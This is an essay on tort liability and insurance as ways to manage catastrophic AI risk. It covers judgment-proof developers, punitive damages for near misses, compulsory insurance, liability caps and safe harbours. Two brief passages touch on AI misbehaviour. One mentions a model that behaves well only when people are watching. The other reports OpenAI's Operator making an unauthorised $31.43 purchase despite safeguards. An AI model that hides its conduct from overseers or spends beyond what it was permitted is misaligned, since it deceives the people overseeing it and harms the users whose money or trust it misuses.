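Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how companies and people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. For example, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on making it safe.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the developer could halve the danger, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, and so prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, by spending $1.5 billion a year on precautions. Under strict liability, the company would save only $1 billion of its $2 billion expected annual liability, so it wouldn't spend the money. Under negligence, it would save the whole $2 billion, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it would take the precautions. But it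 would then owe nothing for the remaining $10 billion of expected harm a year, so that harm wouldn't count against its decision to build.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that the comparison also depends on whether care costs money. If a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway, its victims can't recover money it has already spent on precautions. That makes precautions cheaper for the company, but with a 1 per cent chance of disaster it saves only about a cent per dollar spent.

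Expected liability for a harm that destroyed the courts is zero, however large the harm, because nobody could win a judgment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, ordinary liability covers the smaller part of that harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

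Weil, an American law professor, proposes making developers pay for some of these disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, a court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to reflect the larger risk.

Suppose the developer's system has a 20 per cent chance each year of a near miss, such as a break-in that costs another company $5 million. The developer's assets would cover only $200 billion of a $2 trillion disaster, so it escapes $18 billion a year of expected liability. To offset this, a court would have to award $18 billion / 0.2 = $90 billion after each near miss, which the developer could pay. If the chance of a near miss were only 5 per cent, the award would have to be $360 billion, more than the developer has. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails completely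 for a disaster that gives no warning.

American law is a long way from allowing such awards. The online post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: victims have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. For a $5 million loss, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $45 million, or one two-thousandth of the $90 billion.

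A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it chose 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion, and expert witnesses could probably defend either estimate.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. A company could stop its agents from breaking into other companies during tests but do nothing about a model that behaves well only when people are watching. The same post accepts this objection and proposes that the size of the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. That would be the right principle, but a court would need to understand the model well to apply it.

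### Compulsory insurance

A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Full cover for the $2 trillion would cost at least $20 billion a year, and nine tenths of that would go towards covering damages the developer would never have to pay itself. Governments would therefore have to make insurance compulsory. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend doing so for some uses of AI in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, though several of them work for an insurance group. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

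Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. Both compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements can also exclude small companies whose work would have been worth the risk.

Oil and gas production in Texas provides some evidence. Small producers there often went bankrupt and left the state to clean up their wells, so in the early 2000s Texas made producers provide financial guarantees. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. Most of those that left were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

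Compulsory insurance could work less well for AI because a disaster could cost far more than a developer can insure against. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. Buying that much would raise the expected payment to victims from $2 billion a year to $2.2 billion for the developer with $200 billion. For a start-up with $1 billion and an equally dangerous system, it would raise the payment from $10 million a year to $210 million. Compulsory insurance therefore does more to control small companies than large ones.

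Using figures from mid-2025, Trout also thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, but that many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if their investors had been willing to put in more money. Since its listing, Anthropic has had access to about $250 billion, so it could probably pay. In a larger disaster, though, lenders might withdraw their credit, and victims might have to share what was left with cloud companies, to which Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion.

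### What insurers cover and exclude

Most AI mistakes so far have been small enough for ordinary business insurance to cover. Trout explains that a policy for professional errors may pay if an AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code, and a general liability policy may pay if a product containing the agent injures someone. Few of these policies mention AI, so an insurer can argue that it never agreed to cover AI mistakes, although courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

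Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity. In November 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies. Also in 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by AI systems that perform badly.

Disasters were already largely uninsured. Trout reports that standard policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for any single claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

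Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of disaster cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payment. Cyberattack cover typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He thinks nobody would voluntarily sell disaster cover much above $500 million.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance normally makes people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting their customers, charging careful ones less, and refusing to cover reckless ones. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when these measures outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes.

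Insurers' effect on safety seems to be larger for nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect power stations, and it bases each station's premium partly on what they find. The record in cybersecurity is worse. Some cybersecurity insurers have reduced their customers' liability by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings about an attack secret, which saves the insurer money without making anyone safer.

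Trout concludes that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry, have a few large customers and stand to lose a lot from a single accident. He also prefers strict liability. Under negligence, courts judge care largely by what other companies do, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may not want safety standards to rise, because its customers would find it harder to meet them. He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

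| | The version he expects to fail | The version he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to insure | Many developers and users | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Specific disasters, without the usual exclusions |
| Maximum payment | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Cover from the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

Since nobody would sell $2 billion of cover voluntarily, the government would encourage developers to create a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government would force existing insurers to share the risk. Trout concedes that any insurer would struggle to price dangers nobody has experience of, but he thinks a government agency would struggle too.

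At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its late 2026 rate. That price wouldn't stop anyone from building a profitable system. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, which would make it something like a licensing authority. If it were a mutual, the companies it was supposed to restrain would own it. Trout considers this an advantage, because each company would want to stop the others from ruining the industry's reputation. But the race models suggest that companies may also agree to move fast when it is profitable, and a mutual wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

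Trout doubts that limited assets are the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it fits Gan's result that the contest for the prize explains more of the danger than the harm that developers ignore.

### Shared cover with a cap

The Price-Anderson Act has limited liability for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Each large reactor now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion. Beyond that amount, the operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do.

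Victims get a dependable source of money, and insurers know the most they can lose. Sharing the cost should also give operators a reason to watch each other. Yet Trout points out that operators did little to watch each other after Congress added the shared layer in 1975. They created an effective safety organisation only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they also began paying some premiums in advance. The organisation once gave the government regulator damaging information about a plant's owner, and two of the owner's top executives lost their jobs as a result.

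The same cap would subsidize a rich developer. The company with $200 billion of assets expects to pay $2 billion a year without a cap, but at most $160 million a year with a $16 billion cap. Fewer companies would also share the cost, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a few frontier developers. Five developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion.

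Trout thinks a high enough cap on liability does little harm, because companies run out of useful precautions before their liability reaches the cap. That is plausible for a reactor that already exists, but less convincing for a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system at all, since not building it is also a precaution.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. A safe harbour gives a company immunity from some claims if it accepts outside audits and discloses how its systems work. A no-fault scheme pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

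A safe harbour could encourage companies to reveal problems that they would otherwise hide from potential victims' lawyers. One of Haykel's examples shows why fault can be a poor test of liability, since harm can happen even when nobody has been grossly careless. In 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed safeguards to prevent unauthorised purchases.

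However, immunity is worth only as much as the liability it replaces. Complete immunity would save the developer in the table $6 billion, so it wouldn't accept audits and restrictions that cost $10 billion, even if they prevented $30 billion of harm. Safe harbours are therefore weakest against the largest disasters, where companies already escape most of the cost. They can also leave victims with nothing, so Haykel wants to investigate combining the approaches. A no-fault scheme would pay the victims, but if every developer paid the same contribution regardless of its record, companies would gain nothing by being careful.

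### What liability did to innovation elsewhere

In other industries, liability has sometimes stopped innovation, as developers often warn it will in AI, but it has also created demand for safer products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs were associated with more new products when those costs were low or moderate, and fewer when they were very high.

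Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation in medical devices. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they compared American states that limited damages in malpractice cases with states that didn't, before and after the change. Patents on medical devices fell by about 14 per cent in the states with limits, probably because doctors with less to fear from a lawsuit had less reason to use devices that prevented mistakes. The effect was strongest in the fields where patients sued most often. By the same logic, a hospital that has to pay for dosing errors should pay more for an AI system that makes fewer of them.

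Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), looked at medical implants. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants with a coating containing DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt around 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material per implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents on implants fell by about 36 per cent relative to patents on other medical devices, but the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed.

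AI has a similar supply chain. If a start-up builds a medical product on a frontier developer's model and can't pay for the harm the product does, patients will look for a richer defendant, such as the developer. The developer might then refuse to supply hospitals but keep improving its models for everyone else. In that case, liability would direct the technology away from medicine without slowing the development of human-level AI.

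Makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for the near-collapse of their industry. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, although recessions and a large supply of used aircraft also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production of small piston aircraft, but the industry's shipments had recovered only to about 2,800 in 2000.

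In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) used the 18-year limit to test how ending manufacturers' liability affected safety. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent. Owners who could no longer expect compensation flew less at night and took more precautions, such as wearing seat belts. This supports shifting liability towards users who can prevent accidents themselves, but a stranger whose bank fails because of somebody else's AI system can't take such precautions.

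Liability threatened the supply of vaccines, which society badly needed. By 1986, one American manufacturer charged $11.40 for a dose of its combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, including $8 for liability. Congress then created a no-fault fund for injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied this change together with two policies that increased demand for other vaccines. The number of clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold, but much of that increase may have come from the extra demand.

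Vaccines protect even people who don't receive them, so manufacturers keep little of the benefit, and limiting their liability can make up for this. AI developers also keep only part of the value they create, which is a reasonable argument for giving them some protection from liability. But the worst harm from a vaccine is small compared with its benefits, and nobody can be as confident that this is true of superhuman AI.

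### Liability in a race

Liability can slow a race because it makes rushing more expensive for every company under the same law. In Tan's example, making the player that deployed bear the whole $1,000 billion loss raised the value at which it would deploy from $125 billion to $375 billion. If that player had only $200 billion to lose, the value would rise only to $175 billion, so limited assets remove most of the delay.

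Tougher liability can also give poorer companies an advantage, because a start-up with $1 billion expects to pay only 0.5 per cent of what a developer with $200 billion expects to pay for the same danger. Asset or insurance requirements would reduce this advantage, but they would also reduce the number of competitors.

Weil notes in *The limits of liability* that a foreign developer can still be liable for harming people in a country with strict rules, but that victims may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Without them, strict liability in one country could push some AI development to another, although a developer that wants American customers would still need to keep some assets within reach of American courts.

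Publishing methods creates another gap in liability. If a leading developer publishes its methods and rivals catch up, the leader may then rush and take less care. Weil thinks no court could sensibly hold the leader responsible for the resulting harm. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because the person who misuses a copy may have no money, and the original developer may be abroad or hard to blame. Possible liability for those copies gives a rich developer a reason to keep its weights private but does little to deter a poor one from releasing them.

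*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for putting liability first, whereas other researchers see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Its best argument is that liability acts directly on the difference between a developer's profit and the harm the developer does to others. That works for accidents the developer can afford to pay for. If the damages from a disaster would exceed the developer's assets, only a rule that applies before the system is built can make it account for the full harm. That rule would also need to cover foreign rivals and bind governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and whose officials have more to fear from voters than from damages.
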